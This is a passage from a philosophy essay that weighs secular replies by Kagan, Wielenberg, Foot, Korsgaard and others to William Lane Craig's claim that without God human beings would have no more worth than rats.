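The best-known survey evidence runs against the worry that seeing human beings as animals will make us treat one another worse. Syropoulos, Lifshin and colleagues (2022), in *Bigotry and the human–animal divide*, ran eight studies covering 45 countries, with 60,703 people in nationally representative surveys and 2,846 in online samples. In the United States, people who doubted human evolution reported more prejudice against Black people, immigrants and LGBTQ people. The researchers found similar patterns in Eastern Europe, Muslim countries and Israel, and in two online studies, how similar people felt to animals partly accounted for the link. They told IFLScience, in *People who don't believe in evolution may be more prejudiced against minorities*, that the correlation was "generally small", though it held when they controlled for religiousness, politics,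 income and education. Surveys like these can't show that accepting evolution makes people less prejudiced, because something the researchers didn't measure could influence both. Accepting evolution also isn't the same as accepting naturalism, since many theists believe that human beings evolved. Even an experiment that made people kinder by persuading them of naturalism wouldn't refute Craig. He already grants that unbelievers can live good lives, and he asks whether the people they treat well would have any objective worth if God didn't exist.

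## Human capacities as the ground of special value

The most common reply to Craig is that human beings matter more than rats because they can reason, love, plan for next year and wonder whether something they want to do is wrong. Evolution could have produced these abilities without God, and they are no less real for existing on a tiny planet. But the reply also needs a principle that connects these abilities with worth, and Craig and his critics have mostly argued about whether an atheist is justified in holding one.

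### Kagan's answer

Kagan gave a version of this reply in a debate with Craig at Columbia University in February 2009. *Is God necessary for morality?* (2012) is a summary by a blogger who openly sides with Craig, so it is probably more reliable on the order of the questions than on Kagan's wording. Kagan proposed that hurting people is wrong and helping them is right, and said that these are facts, not opinions. He added that moral rules may need no commander, just as the law of non-contradiction needs no lawgiver.

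Craig asked what makes it wrong to harm people if naturalism is true, since other animals harm each other too. Kagan answered that human beings can understand the morality of what they do. That explains why a person can have duties and a lion can't, but not why a person has a duty not to harm people, so Craig asked again. According to the blogger, Kagan then said that human beings can do things other animals can't, such as calculus and poetry.

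Put like that, the answer is weak, because most people never learn calculus and it is no less wrong to murder them. Kagan may have meant that abilities like these fill a human life with things that a murderer takes away. That is a good reason to think that killing a woman is worse than killing a rat, since she has more to lose, but it gives no reason to think that her toothache matters more than a rat's equally painful one. Later in the evening Kagan said that it is wrong to make animals feel pain, so he didn't intend his rule against hurting to protect only human beings.

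Kagan also suggested that the rules of morality are those that perfectly rational people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Whether such people would favour human beings depends on whether they know that they will all be human. If they do, they have little selfish reason to protect rats, but if any of them might turn out to be a rat, they will want a rule against tormenting rats.

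In *Contemporary Moral Arguments*, a written answer to a reader, Craig (2009) objected that this committee of perfectly rational people doesn't exist and so can't be the foundation of anything that does. That doesn't follow, since a bridge can be too weak for a forty-tonne lorry even if no such lorry ever crosses it. Craig also asked why the committee's agreement would oblige anyone, which is a harder question. If perfectly rational people would forbid torture, they would presumably have a reason, such as what torture does to its victim. But then that reason seems to explain why torture is wrong without any need for the committee.

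### Harm and well-being

In his 2004 book with Craig, Sinnott-Armstrong said that rape is immoral because it "harms the victim in terrible ways". The victim feels pain, loses her freedom and is subordinated, and no benefit to anyone justifies this. Wielenberg states the general principle behind this answer, which is that it is wrong to knowingly inflict suffering, subordination and loss of freedom on someone else unless doing so produces benefits that outweigh these harms.

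Craig asked why anyone should think, given atheism, that harming people has any moral dimension. He also called Sinnott-Armstrong's explanation circular, because it amounts to saying that an act is morally unjustified if it causes morally unjustified harm ("no duh!"). Wielenberg thinks the charge of circularity is mistaken, because Sinnott-Armstrong explained one moral fact by a more general one. Similarly, an electrician who says that a wire conducts because it is copper and copper conducts hasn't explained why copper conducts, but he hasn't argued in a circle.

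Craig's other question remains, and he didn't mention that Sinnott-Armstrong's answer also fails to explain what we owe other animals. The point that lower animals aren't moral agents explains only why they have no duties, and rats still feel pain and can lose their freedom. According to *Morality Without God*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book of his, Sinnott-Armstrong's secular account starts from the idea that we shouldn't harm anyone without adequate reason, and he adds that we must judge impartially what counts as adequate. If "anyone" includes rats, the account gives them moral status too. That is enough to resist Craig's claim that nothing has value without God, but it doesn't put human beings above other animals.

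The same is true of Harris's account, which ties goodness to the well-being of conscious creatures. A rat is conscious, so its well-being counts. Human beings will often come first, but only because more well-being is at stake: they can dread next week's operation or grieve for a friend for years, and a rat presumably can't. When the stakes are equal, it makes no difference that one of the creatures is human. If enough rats are in pain, their suffering will outweigh one person's. And if there were aliens whose feelings were a thousand times as deep as ours, they would take priority over us for the same reason that we usually take priority over rats.

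In his debate with Harris, Craig also argued that goodness can't be the same thing as well-being. Harris had conceded in his book that rapists and thieves might conceivably be as happy as good people, and Craig replied that if people can be happy without being good, happiness and goodness are not the same thing. Harris could answer that a thief's happiness may be a good thing even though the thief is a bad man. But even if that answer saves his account, it doesn't give human beings priority over other animals.

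### Wielenberg's principle

Wielenberg states a principle about abilities outright. He holds that, necessarily, a being has certain rights and obligations if it can do all of the following:

- reason
- suffer
- experience happiness
- tell right from wrong
- choose between right and wrong
- set goals for itself

Wielenberg says that evolution endowed human beings with rights, including life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. He deliberately uses the wording of the Declaration of Independence to reply to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote there that a Creator endowed all men with these rights.

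If a man has a right to life, you may not kill him just because his death would do slightly more good than harm, and harm and well-being alone don't explain why. An account based on rights comes closer to dignity than Harris's does, though it doesn't settle whether a large enough benefit could override the right.

In a footnote, Wielenberg says having all these abilities is enough for having the rights, but he doesn't say it is necessary. His principle therefore doesn't imply that rats lack a right to life. To conclude that human beings have special value, he would need a second principle, such as that a being with only some of the abilities has weaker rights. His 2009 paper doesn't supply one and didn't need to, because he was answering Craig's claim that without God human beings would have no rights or duties at all.

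### Supervenience and basic ethical facts

Supervenience rules out any moral difference without a non-moral one. If a judge sentences one thief to a year in prison and another to ten, and says that the second sentence is fairer, the cases must also differ in some other way, such as the length of the thieves' criminal records.

Supervenience is a modest requirement. Someone who thought that people with large feet had greater worth could satisfy it, as long as he gave equal worth to everyone whose feet were the same size. Supervenience implies that worth depends on non-moral features of some kind, but we need a further principle to identify which ones.

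Wielenberg's theory of where such principles come from has several parts:

1. A state of affairs is a way things could be, such as a bottle's being on a desk. A fact is a state of affairs that obtains, meaning that things really are that way.
2. Some facts could have been otherwise, since somebody could have put the bottle on the floor. Others are necessary and hold in every possible world.
3. Other facts explain many facts. The bottle is four feet above the ground because it is on the desk. A fact that no other fact explains is *brute*.
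4. A basic ethical fact is an ethical fact that is both necessary and brute, and also substantive, unlike the fact that all bachelors are unmarried. Wielenberg's example is that pain is bad in itself.

Basic ethical facts, combined with ordinary facts, explain other ethical facts. Suppose it is a basic ethical fact that any being with the six abilities Wielenberg lists has a right to life. Anna has those abilities, so she has that right. Anna's existence is a matter of luck, and perhaps so is the existence of any creature like her, but the principle would be true even if no such creature had evolved.

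The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie found this puzzling. We say that an act is wrong *because* it is deliberately cruel, and Mackie asked what in the world "because" could mean here. Cruelty doesn't logically entail wrongness, yet the two don't merely happen to occur together. In 2009, Wielenberg answered that "because" stands for necessity, meaning that causing pain just for fun is wrong in every possible world.

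Necessity doesn't seem to be enough. Seven is a prime number in every possible world where someone causes pain for fun, but the cruelty doesn't make it prime. Wielenberg later proposed a stronger connection in *Robust Ethics* (2014), suggesting that an act's non-moral features *cause* it to have its moral features. He compared this to the way many theists think God's willing something brings it about.

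### Craig's objections

In a 2003 book based on his debate with the philosopher Antony Flew, Craig complained that theories of this kind take a "shopping list" approach. Their defenders pick some natural feature of human life, such as pleasure, and declare it good. He thinks they need to explain why moral properties should attach to that feature at all.

Craig found support for this complaint in Kagan's own work. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), as Craig quotes it, Kagan wrote that moral principles without an adequate explanation keep a "taint of arbitrariness". Kagan granted that explanations may have to end somewhere, but said this was no excuse for ending them "at a superficial level".

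Wielenberg's principle about rights looks vulnerable to this criticism. Six abilities are a lot for a single basic fact to include, and it is natural to ask what they have in common. Setting goals, for example, might matter because a creature with goals can suffer more kinds of disappointment, or it might matter for some other reason. Perhaps a simpler principle explains why the combination is enough for rights. Wielenberg could welcome that, since he needs only *some* ethical facts to be basic, but he would then have to say what the simpler principle is.

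In his opening speech against Wielenberg, printed in Reasonable Faith's *Highlights From Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part One* (2018), Craig developed his objection that the theory is implausible. He called Wielenberg's view a form of Platonism because it includes abstract objects, which exist outside space and can't cause anything. He quoted the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who thinks a pen is more like God than like the number 4. Van Inwagen concludes that nobody should believe in abstract objects without a very strong argument. Craig thinks theists can explain morality without abstract objects, because God is a concrete being with causal powers.

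Craig then asked how a physical situation could "reach out" and connect with an abstract object, and he called Wielenberg's account "a sort of Voodoo metaphysics". When two people love each other, he said, something has to ensure that their love picks out goodness rather than badness or the square root of two. In his view, God could choose which properties things have, but a physical situation can't.

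Part of this objection would apply to any property. If properties are abstract objects, so is roundness, but nobody asks how a rubber ball becomes connected to roundness instead of squareness. And if there are no abstract objects, a ball can still be round, so perhaps an act can still be wrong. In the 2009 paper, Wielenberg says he needs no entities stranger than the properties and states of affairs that many philosophers, including the theist Alvin Plantinga, already accept.

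Craig's point about explanation is stronger. We can see why a ball has to be round from how its parts are arranged, but we can't deduce that a cruel act is wrong from everything a scientist could tell us about it unless we already accept some moral principle. Wielenberg agrees, but he thinks basic ethical facts are simply like this, and that Craig's view also relies on such facts.

### Two shopping lists

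Craig and Moreland rely on the philosopher Robert Adams for the details of how God grounds goodness and duty. Adams argued in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) that the good is God in roughly the way that water is H₂O. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and they can likewise talk about goodness without having God in mind.

Adams can explain some necessary moral truths, such as that mercy makes a character good. On Adams's theory, mercy is good because God is merciful, and to be good is to resemble God in the right way. But Adams doesn't explain why the good exists or why it is merciful. If the good *is* God, you can't explain the existence of the good by pointing to God, any more than you can explain why there is water by saying there is H₂O.

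Wielenberg concludes that both sides have shopping lists:

| Adams, Craig and Moreland | Wielenberg |
|---|---|
| There is a being worthy of worship. | Pain is bad in itself. |
| If the good commands you to do something, you must do it. | It is wrong to inflict pain just for fun. |
| The better the commander's character, the more reason there is to obey. | It is just to give people what they deserve. |

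Craig has said that everyone except a nihilist needs some ultimate standard of value, and that God is "the least arbitrary stopping point". If "arbitrary" means "without further explanation", God is no less arbitrary than the badness of pain. Craig may mean instead that it is simpler to stop with one perfect being than with a long list of separate truths. That would be a real advantage, but he needs more than the perfect being, because he also has to connect that being with our duties.

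Neither column contains anything about the special value of human beings. An atheist could accept everything in the right-hand column and still believe that a rat matters as much as a person. To conclude that humans have special value, Wielenberg needs to add a principle about abilities, and Craig needs to add one about resembling God or being loved by God.

### The 2018 debate

Craig and Wielenberg debated at North Carolina State University in February 2018. They had exchanged written speeches over about fourteen months, with six weeks for each reply, and improvised only when answering the audience. They published the debate in 2020 as *A Debate on God and Morality*, with responses by Moreland, Baggett, Linville, Wes Morriston and Michael Huemer.

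In Reasonable Faith's *Moral Debate With Erik Wielenberg, Part One* (2018), Craig explained that he still thinks there would be no objective moral values without God, but that he had argued only that theism provides a better foundation for them than atheism does. He chose this weaker thesis because it is easier to defend, but it gives much less support to the comparison between people and rats. If atheism provides a worse but possible explanation of human worth, people could be worth more than rats even if God doesn't exist.

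In the questions after the debate, printed in Reasonable Faith's *Highlights From Debate with Erik Wielenberg. Part Two* (2018), someone asked Craig why we should obey God's commands. Craig answered that his theory identifies our obligations with God's commands, so the question doesn't arise. He also said that God might command us to obey all his commands, including that one.

The second answer fails. If a stranger ordered you to obey all his orders, including that one, you would still have no duty to obey him. If God's command is different, it must be because of something about God, such as his goodness or authority, and then we need a principle that commands from such a being create duties. Craig's first answer is reasonable, but it helps Wielenberg just as much. Wielenberg told the same audience that he and Craig both need "moral axioms" and disagree only about which ones.

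Wielenberg also defended the idea that natural features cause moral ones. If you see a child on fire, he said, the natural features of the situation cause you to have an obligation to help. He admitted that he couldn't say how, but pointed out that in physics, too, we eventually can't explain how a cause produces its effect. He also noted that Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia had asked how a non-physical soul could move a body, which is a problem for Craig.

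Craig replied that we know from experience that our minds move our bodies, even if we don't know how, just as a doctor can know that a drug works without knowing how. But he said that we have no such knowledge that natural features produce moral ones. Yet Craig surely agrees that the burning child's pain has something to do with why you should help. If the child were an actor in a fireproof suit, you would have no duty to help. Both men accept that natural facts make a moral difference, but they disagree about whether those facts could do so without God.

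Craig's remaining objections concerned duty and choice. On Wielenberg's view, you have a duty to do whatever you have decisive moral reasons to do. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and pass a drowning baby on the way, your reasons for saving the baby outweigh the promise. Craig objected that this would turn heroism into a duty, since a soldier may have excellent moral reasons to die for his friends. Wielenberg could reply that what the soldier would lose also counts, so his reasons for dying needn't be decisive.

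The objection about choice is a greater threat to the argument from abilities. Wielenberg accepts that physical events have only physical causes. Craig inferred that, on this view, our thoughts do not affect what we do, and that we are machines without moral obligations. If he is right, nobody can choose between right and wrong in the morally relevant sense. Wielenberg's principle about rights could then be true without applying to any human being, because nobody would have all six abilities. Compatibilists deny that physical causes rule out choice. If they are wrong, Wielenberg could try to base rights on the other five abilities, though a being that can't choose what to do can hardly set goals for itself either. Humans would still be able to suffer, but that ability would not distinguish them from rats.

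### How anyone could know the principle

Craig also argued in 2018 that Wielenberg's view makes moral knowledge impossible. Linville had made a similar argument about moral beliefs. Craig adapted his version from Plantinga, and it gives naturalists a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including naturalism.

Craig's notes to the speech describe Wielenberg's answer. Suppose your mind unconsciously classifies an act as deliberately cruel, and this triggers the belief that the act is wrong. Suppose also that cruelty makes acts wrong. Then the act's cruelty explains both why you hold the belief and why it is true, so it is no coincidence that your belief is true.

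This works if cruelty does make acts wrong, but a sceptic can ask how we know that. In another species, classifying someone as a stranger might trigger the belief that this individual doesn't matter. If being a stranger really did make someone matter less, that species' beliefs would be reliable too, and its members could defend them exactly as Wielenberg defends ours. So Wielenberg explains how moral knowledge is possible, but he can't use the explanation to prove that we have it, or that we know rational creatures matter more than rats.

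Tyler McNabb (2018) defends Craig on this point in *Wile E. Coyote and the Craggy Rocks Below*. He argues that Wielenberg can't make sense of robust moral knowledge, and that his theory fails to capture moral phenomenology, or what moral life is like from the inside. Moral experience seems to me to have too little detail to decide between Craig's view and Wielenberg's. Someone who sees a child drowning usually thinks about the child, and may not be aware of a command or an abstract fact.

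### Persons in a godless world

Morriston (2011), in *God and the ontological foundation of morality*, argues that Craig has a weak case for saying that morality would be "groundless and illusory" without God. He also objects to Craig's account of how God grounds morality.

Morriston cites Lynne Rudder Baker's *Persons and Bodies* (2000), which offers materialists a way to say that human beings are more than animals. Baker held that a body constitutes a person without being identical to the person, much as a block of marble constitutes a statue but existed before the statue did. A body constitutes a person once it supports a first-person perspective, which in its full form is the ability to think of oneself *as* oneself.

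If Baker is right, a world without God or souls could contain persons as well as bodies, and a person wouldn't be "just" a body. Something new would have come into existence when the first creature thought about itself in this way. But this doesn't show that the new thing is worth more. A statue isn't always better than the marble it is made of. An atheist still needs a moral principle to explain why persons matter more than rats.

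### Which requirements abilities meet

An appeal to human abilities meets the first of the four requirements, that humans have greater worth than other animals, better than it meets the rest. Many humans can weigh reasons and act on moral principles, and as far as anyone knows, rats can't. If it is a basic ethical fact that such abilities give a being greater worth, then most people have greater worth than any rat. Harris's account doesn't meet even this requirement, because other animals can also feel well or badly.

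The second requirement is that human beings have equal worth. Wielenberg's principle partly meets it. Anna and a Nobel laureate can both reason, so both have the right to life, however much better the laureate reasons. But like all threshold views, the principle leaves unexplained why better reasoners don't have greater worth. Wielenberg could posit another basic ethical fact, that what matters is having the ability, not how much of it one has. Craig could, with some justification, call that an addition to the shopping list.

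Basing worth on abilities does badly on the third requirement, that nobody can lose their worth. Wielenberg calls the rights "unalienable", but his principle no longer covers a woman once a stroke has destroyed her ability to reason. She may keep her rights for some other reason, since he never says that the six abilities are necessary for having rights. The principle also leaves out newborns and some people with severe cognitive disabilities.

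Whether abilities meet the fourth requirement, objectivity, depends on the principle that connects them with worth. Anna's ability to reason is an objective fact, but it doesn't follow that reasoning beings objectively matter more. If Wielenberg is right about basic ethical facts, that claim could also be an objective fact, because human opinion doesn't make such facts true. If he is wrong, the belief that reasoning beings matter more might be only a preference they have for their own kind.

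### Atheism or naturalism

Craig calls Wielenberg a naturalist. Wielenberg told the audience in 2018 that he isn't a "hardcore" one, because he believes in irreducible moral features as well as the physical world. In a footnote to the 2009 paper, he says that he used to call his view a kind of naturalism but that "non-naturalism" is the better name. He doesn't believe in God or think that anything non-physical interferes with physics. But if naturalism is the view that only the natural world exists, it rules out non-natural moral facts just as it rules out souls.

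Wielenberg's theory can therefore defend atheism against Craig's argument, but not naturalism. If Wielenberg is right, objective moral values exist whether or not God does, so line 1 of the moral argument is false. But he also says that moral properties don't reduce to natural ones. Anyone who accepts that and also insists that only natural things exist has to conclude that nothing has moral value. Wielenberg is thus closer to Craig than to Harris about what follows from strict naturalism.

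A naturalist who wants to keep human worth has to say that moral facts are natural facts. The American philosopher Richard Boyd and others have defended views of this kind, and they can borrow the comparison with water that Adams uses for God. Perhaps having greater worth just is having certain abilities, even though "worth" and "ability" don't mean the same thing. Chemists who discovered that water is H₂O weren't redefining "water", so a naturalist who makes this claim need not be merely redefining "worth", as Craig accused Harris of doing with "good". But the chemists had experiments to support them. A naturalist who says that greater worth is the ability to reason, rather than the ability to suffer, has to argue from our moral judgments about people and animals, and Singer and Craig disagree about those judgments.

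## Human nature and rational agency as the ground of special value

Craig complains that atheists draw up a shopping list of good things without explaining why anything belongs on it. Aristotle offered a way to decide what belongs there. He thought that we find out what is good for human beings by finding out what sort of thing a human being is, just as we have to know what eyes do before we can tell a good eye from a bad one.

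### Fernández Gel's reply to Craig

Fernández Gel uses this idea against line 1 of the moral argument. He argues, without appealing to God, that objective value requires only that human beings have a nature and that this nature has an end, which Aristotle called *eudaimonia*, or flourishing. Actions are then good if they help a person flourish and bad if they prevent it. A man who thinks the best life consists of bodily pleasures is as mistaken as one who thinks lead is nutritious, however many people agree with him.

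Fernández Gel derives duties in the same way:

1. Murder is contrary to human flourishing.
2. All human beings necessarily want to flourish.
3. I am a human being.
4. So I ought not to murder.

On Fernández Gel's view, moral duties depend on a desire to flourish, but they apply to everyone because nobody can help having it. By contrast, "If you want to stay healthy, eat your vegetables" gives no reason to someone who doesn't care about his health. Fernández Gel admits that this dependence on a desire means duties aren't objective in Craig's strict sense. He thinks it is enough that they are inescapable, since nobody can get rid of a duty by disagreeing with it.

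Fernández Gel also thinks that Craig has already conceded the main point. In a 2009 reply to the philosopher Mark Murphy, Craig wrote that he was "inclined to agree that prudential value", meaning what is good *for* someone, "is independent of God". Craig granted that even under naturalism we could say what makes a human being well off, just as we can for other animals. Fernández Gel takes this to mean that human beings would still have a nature with an end.

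Craig's concession doesn't commit him to the view that human beings have natures with ends. We can say that shelter from the wind is good for a candle flame, because it keeps the flame alight, without thinking that the flame has any end. Someone could think of human well-being in the same way, as a matter of what keeps people healthy and content. But if human beings do have natures with ends, then, as Fernández Gel points out, Craig would have to show that such natures couldn't exist without God in order to defend line 1. That would turn the moral argument into something more like an argument from design.

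### Whether nature has ends without God

The English philosopher Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that we can't describe living things without referring to ends, though many naturalists would agree with Craig that a godless nature has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* traces her argument to her student Michael Thompson. To see that an animal is eating, and not just that matter is going into it, we have to know what normally nourishes animals of its kind. A fern and a rubbish heap can both grow, but only the fern's growth can go wrong. Not every oddity is a defect, though, since a blue tit without the blue patch on its head lives perfectly well.

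Foot thought a cruel or unjust person also has a defect, but in the will. She wrote that other animals go for the good things they see, while human beings "go for what they see as good". So we judge people partly by how well they respond to reasons, and Foot thought what counts as responding well depends on what human beings need.

The main objection comes from evolution. When biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, they can mean roughly that hearts spread because they pumped blood. If human ends are of this kind, a man who fathers thirty children and abandons them may be living well, and a nun is living badly. Foot rejected such conclusions. She accepted that being unable to reproduce is a defect but denied that choosing not to is one, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good".

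That reply leads to a dilemma from the philosopher Scott Woodcock, which Jordan discusses. Either Foot's natural norms have morally objectionable results, or she avoids those results by using a standard that doesn't come from natural norms. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard goes beyond what is typical in nature but doesn't think this ruins her theory. Jordan may be right, but the extra standard makes the theory less useful against Craig, who will ask where it comes from.

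The theist philosopher John Hare questions Foot's view that a wolf is defective if it shares the food but doesn't join the hunt. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Section 4.4.2, “Good Roots and Good Wolves”*, Hare replies that whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances, so there is no definite answer to how common it ought to be in a species. If packs with one idler in ten did better than packs with none, it would be hard to say that the idler falls short of what a wolf should be. Hare thinks Foot's generalisations suit a view on which each species has an essence.

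Foot's defenders answer that her claims are about what it takes to recognise something as alive, and that biologists rely on the same kind of judgment whenever they identify an organism. If this is right, naturalists can speak of ends without a designer. But these ends may have little authority over us. Levy (2009) allows that Foot may have described some sort of goodness, but argues that it can't support an account of rational choice or a defence of the traditional virtues. A burglar might agree that he is defective as a human being and care no more about it than about being colour-blind.

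Foot's reply to the burglar was that we shouldn't first decide what it is rational to do and then ask whether morality meets that standard. She gave the example of a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. She thought we should question any theory of rationality that makes his choice look doubtful.

Craig thinks that in such cases, without God, morality and self-interest often collide and we have no rational way to choose between them. Fernández Gel denies that they ever really collide, arguing that a life that ends bravely is better than a longer one preserved by cowardice. That is hard to believe of a boy who might have lived another sixty years and regretted only part of them. Foot's answer is more plausible because it doesn't require the boy's death to have been good for him. But it also means that his duty didn't come from his desire to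 flourish, whereas Fernández Gel says duties come from that desire.

### Guinea pigs

In the reply to Murphy, Craig also argued that we can work out objectively what makes a guinea pig flourish, yet nobody concludes that its flourishing is morally good or that we have a duty to promote it. He asked why it isn't speciesism to treat human flourishing differently.

Fernández Gel answers that each species has its own good. Human beings don't need a reason for choosing human flourishing, because they don't choose it from a range of options. They pursue it in everything they do, even when they are badly wrong about what it involves. A flourishing human life includes looking after relatives, friends and other people, but it need not include promoting the flourishing of guinea pigs. Caring for animals may still have a place in it, for instance by making someone more patient.

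This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that human beings are worth more. A goalkeeper has a reason to defend her own net that doesn't apply to the other team's, even though hers is no more valuable. Guinea pigs who could reason might have an equally good reason to put guinea pigs first. So an Aristotelian can justify favouring human beings and still agree with Craig that, without God, they are worth no more than other animals.

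The account also has trouble explaining how anyone can be wronged. According to the four-line argument above, I ought not to murder you because murder is bad for *me*. An Aristotelian can reply that a flourishing person cares about others for their own sake, so a man who visits you in hospital only to improve his own character is not a good friend. But if a good friend is right to care about you for your own sake, something about you must make it right, and we can't identify it from facts about the friend's flourishing.

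### Rational bees

The same gap appears when Fernández Gel returns to Darwin's bees, with their sacred duty to kill their brothers. He considers two answers.

The first option is to accept that morality varies by species. If bees could reason, their flourishing might require killing their brothers, and then doing so would be right for them. "Parents ought to care for their offspring" would be short for "*Human* parents ought to care for their offspring". Fernández Gel finds a precedent in Aquinas, who wrote that moving upwards is good for fire and bad for earth because they have different natures. He also quotes the Thomist philosopher Edward Feser, who suggests that God could perhaps create beings for whom torturing babies for fun would be good. So a theist who bases goodness on a creature's nature faces this problem too.

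Fernández Gel finds this answer consistent but disturbing. The bee's brother can presumably think, make plans and beg for his life, and it is hard to believe that killing him is fine because of his species.

The second answer is that becoming rational changes a creature's nature. A bee that can reason may still feel an urge to kill her daughter, but she can recognise what her daughter is worth. She might come to see the urge as left over from before bees could reason, and learn to resist it, as people have learned to resist some of their own urges. On this view, every rational being has dignity, and murdering or torturing one is wrong for any creature that can understand what it is doing.

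This second answer gives people greater worth than rats, assuming that rats aren't rational. It wouldn't give them greater worth than rational bees, but few believers in human dignity would object to that. The problem, as Fernández Gel says, is that dignity no longer comes from the ends of a particular species. The naturalist has to explain what dignity is, how people detect it by reason, and how dignity and reason both came to exist without an astronomical coincidence. Fernández Gel therefore advises theists to drop the argument from objective morality and argue from dignity instead, as Linville does.

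### Korsgaard's argument from choice

Kant thought that rational beings have dignity and that reason itself can show us this. Korsgaard developed his argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), a book based on lectures. She begins with a difference between people and other animals. A dog that wants a biscuit goes for the biscuit. A woman who wants one can notice that she wants it and ask herself whether that is a reason to take it. Once she has asked, she can't simply let the desire move her. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

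1. Because we can step back from our desires, we can act on one only if we treat it as a reason.
2. To decide which desires are reasons, we need some idea of who we are. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*, a description under which you value yourself, such as being a mother or a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist has a reason to keep a patient's secret that a gossip columnist doesn't have.
3. You could give up many of these identities, but you couldn't give up all of them and still have reasons to act.
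4. You need such an identity because you are a human being, meaning an animal that can't act without reasons. So your other identities can give you reasons only if you treat being human, in this sense, as important.
5. Therefore, if you are to act at all, you must value your own humanity.

Korsgaard gives a shorter version of her argument in a later paper, *Valuing Our Humanity*. To value people, she says, is to confer value on the things they choose or care about. You treat your own interests as worth pursuing just because they are yours, so you already value yourself.

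The fourth step is probably the weakest, because having a reason that comes from some fact about yourself doesn't always commit you to valuing that fact. An alcoholic has a reason to stay out of bars because he is an alcoholic, but he needn't value being one. Korsgaard could reply that he stays out of bars because he thinks his life is worth protecting, and that this is the valuing she means. That is plausible for him, but perhaps not for everyone. A mother who despises herself may still think her children are worth feeding because of what they are like, not because she chose to care about them.

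Even if the argument works, it shows only that we must *treat* ourselves as valuable, not that we are valuable. Similarly, a juror must treat a defendant as innocent until proven guilty, but the defendant may still be guilty. Korsgaard would say that the comparison fails because there is a fact about what the defendant did, but no separate fact about value for us to get right or wrong. In her view, to call something good is to say that it survives reflection. Those who believe in basic ethical facts, such as Wielenberg, would reject this.

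Still, Korsgaard's view partly meets Craig's own standard. She can agree with him that the Holocaust would have been evil even if everyone had come to approve of it. People who deny that human beings have worth still make choices, and if she is right, each choice commits them to the value they deny. But if nobody had ever valued anything, her view would give no basis for saying that anything was good.

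Korsgaard also has to show that valuing my own humanity commits me to valuing yours. She admits that consistency isn't enough, since an egoist can grant that your aims matter to you exactly as his matter to him, and still ignore yours. She answers that reasons are public, like the meanings of words. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot and you picture a pink one, you have got it wrong, and if you know English, you can hardly hear my words as mere noise. Suppose a stranger is tormenting me and I ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. He would think so simply because he is *someone*, and since I am someone too, by the same reasoning he has an obligation to stop tormenting me.

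This may work on most people, but understanding a reason is different from sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to trap her queen, but she doesn't take this as a reason to help. Korsgaard is right that we often reason together, as when a teacher and a student look for a time to meet, but she needs the stronger claim that we can't consistently refuse to do so.

### Why Korsgaard doesn't rank people above animals

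Korsgaard has never concluded that human beings have special value, though her argument might seem to imply it, since only they, as far as we know, can reflect on their desires in this way. At the end of the same lectures, she argued that an animal's cry, like a person's words, is more than mere noise, and that animals can therefore put us under obligations too.

She took this much further in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) describes all value as "tethered", meaning that whatever is good is good *for* someone and whatever is important is important *to* someone. One review of *Fellow Creatures* gives the example of coffee, which matters because it matters to us, and acorns, which matter because they matter to squirrels. Korsgaard thinks there is no further point of view from which we could rank people and squirrels. As Sebo (2019) puts the argument,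 human beings could be more important than other animals only if they were more important to everyone, presumably including squirrels.

Bernard Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view, but he concluded that we may put human beings first, whereas Korsgaard concludes that the question of who matters more makes no sense. Craig could answer that God has the point of view she says is missing. But she could ask why being more important to God isn't just another tethered kind of importance, and Craig would then have to explain what gives God's view its authority.

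Korsgaard also rejects two familiar reasons for thinking that we are superior to other animals or have better lives. One is that only human beings are moral. She replies that moral standards don't apply to a rat, so a rat can't do badly by them. The other is that only human beings can enjoy music or understand science. She replies that these things aren't good for a creature that can't appreciate them, so its life is no worse for lacking them. Her second reply is harder to accept. If a child lost the ability to enjoy music, we would think that she had lost something, even if she no longer missed it. Korsgaard can say that music is still good for the child because of the kind of creature she is. But then she can't say whether it is better to be that kind of creature, and the appeal to music was meant to show that it is.

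Her case for the moral standing of animals starts from Kant's claim that in choosing, we see ourselves as ends in ourselves. She finds two ideas in this claim. In the active one, I see myself as able to make laws for myself and others through my choices. In the passive one, I see myself as a creature whose good is worth pursuing. When I take a painkiller, I treat my relief as worth having because things can go well or badly for me, not because I can reason. Things can also go well or badly for a rat, so I have to treat its good as worth pursuing.

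Kant himself denied that we owe anything to animals. He thought we should be kind to them because cruelty to animals makes us crueller to people. Korsgaard replies that if an animal is enough like a person for us to be *cruel* to it, then cruelty to it is wrong for the same reason as cruelty to people. The same reply applies to an Aristotelian who says that tormenting a guinea pig is bad only because it damages the tormentor's character.

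The New York Review of Books explains that for Korsgaard something is absolutely good only if it is good for everyone, and that she argues, rather than assumes, that the good of conscious creatures meets this condition. Calling an animal's good "absolutely valuable" therefore need not conflict with saying that all value is tethered. A critic can still ask why the same kind of argument couldn't show that everyone should give more weight to a person's good. Korsgaard's answer depends on the passive idea. If I value my own good simply because I am a creature who can fare well or badly, being rational adds nothing to its weight, whereas if I value it partly because I am rational, the argument doesn't apply to rats at all.

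Tethered value also changes the case of the two boats, one carrying a human being and the other eleven dogs. Korsgaard doesn't allow goods to be added up across different creatures, so nobody could argue that the dogs have a higher total. But she would then need a reason other than a higher total for saving five people instead of one.

Korsgaard therefore agrees with Craig's comparison, at least in denying that people are more important than rats. But Craig uses the comparison to suggest that people would be worthless without God, whereas she thinks that both people and rats are ends in themselves. According to Metapsychology's *Fellow Creatures*, she writes that what is special about human beings is "not that we are the universe's darlings". If she is right about animals, comparing people with rats does not demean people.

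### Rules for rational people

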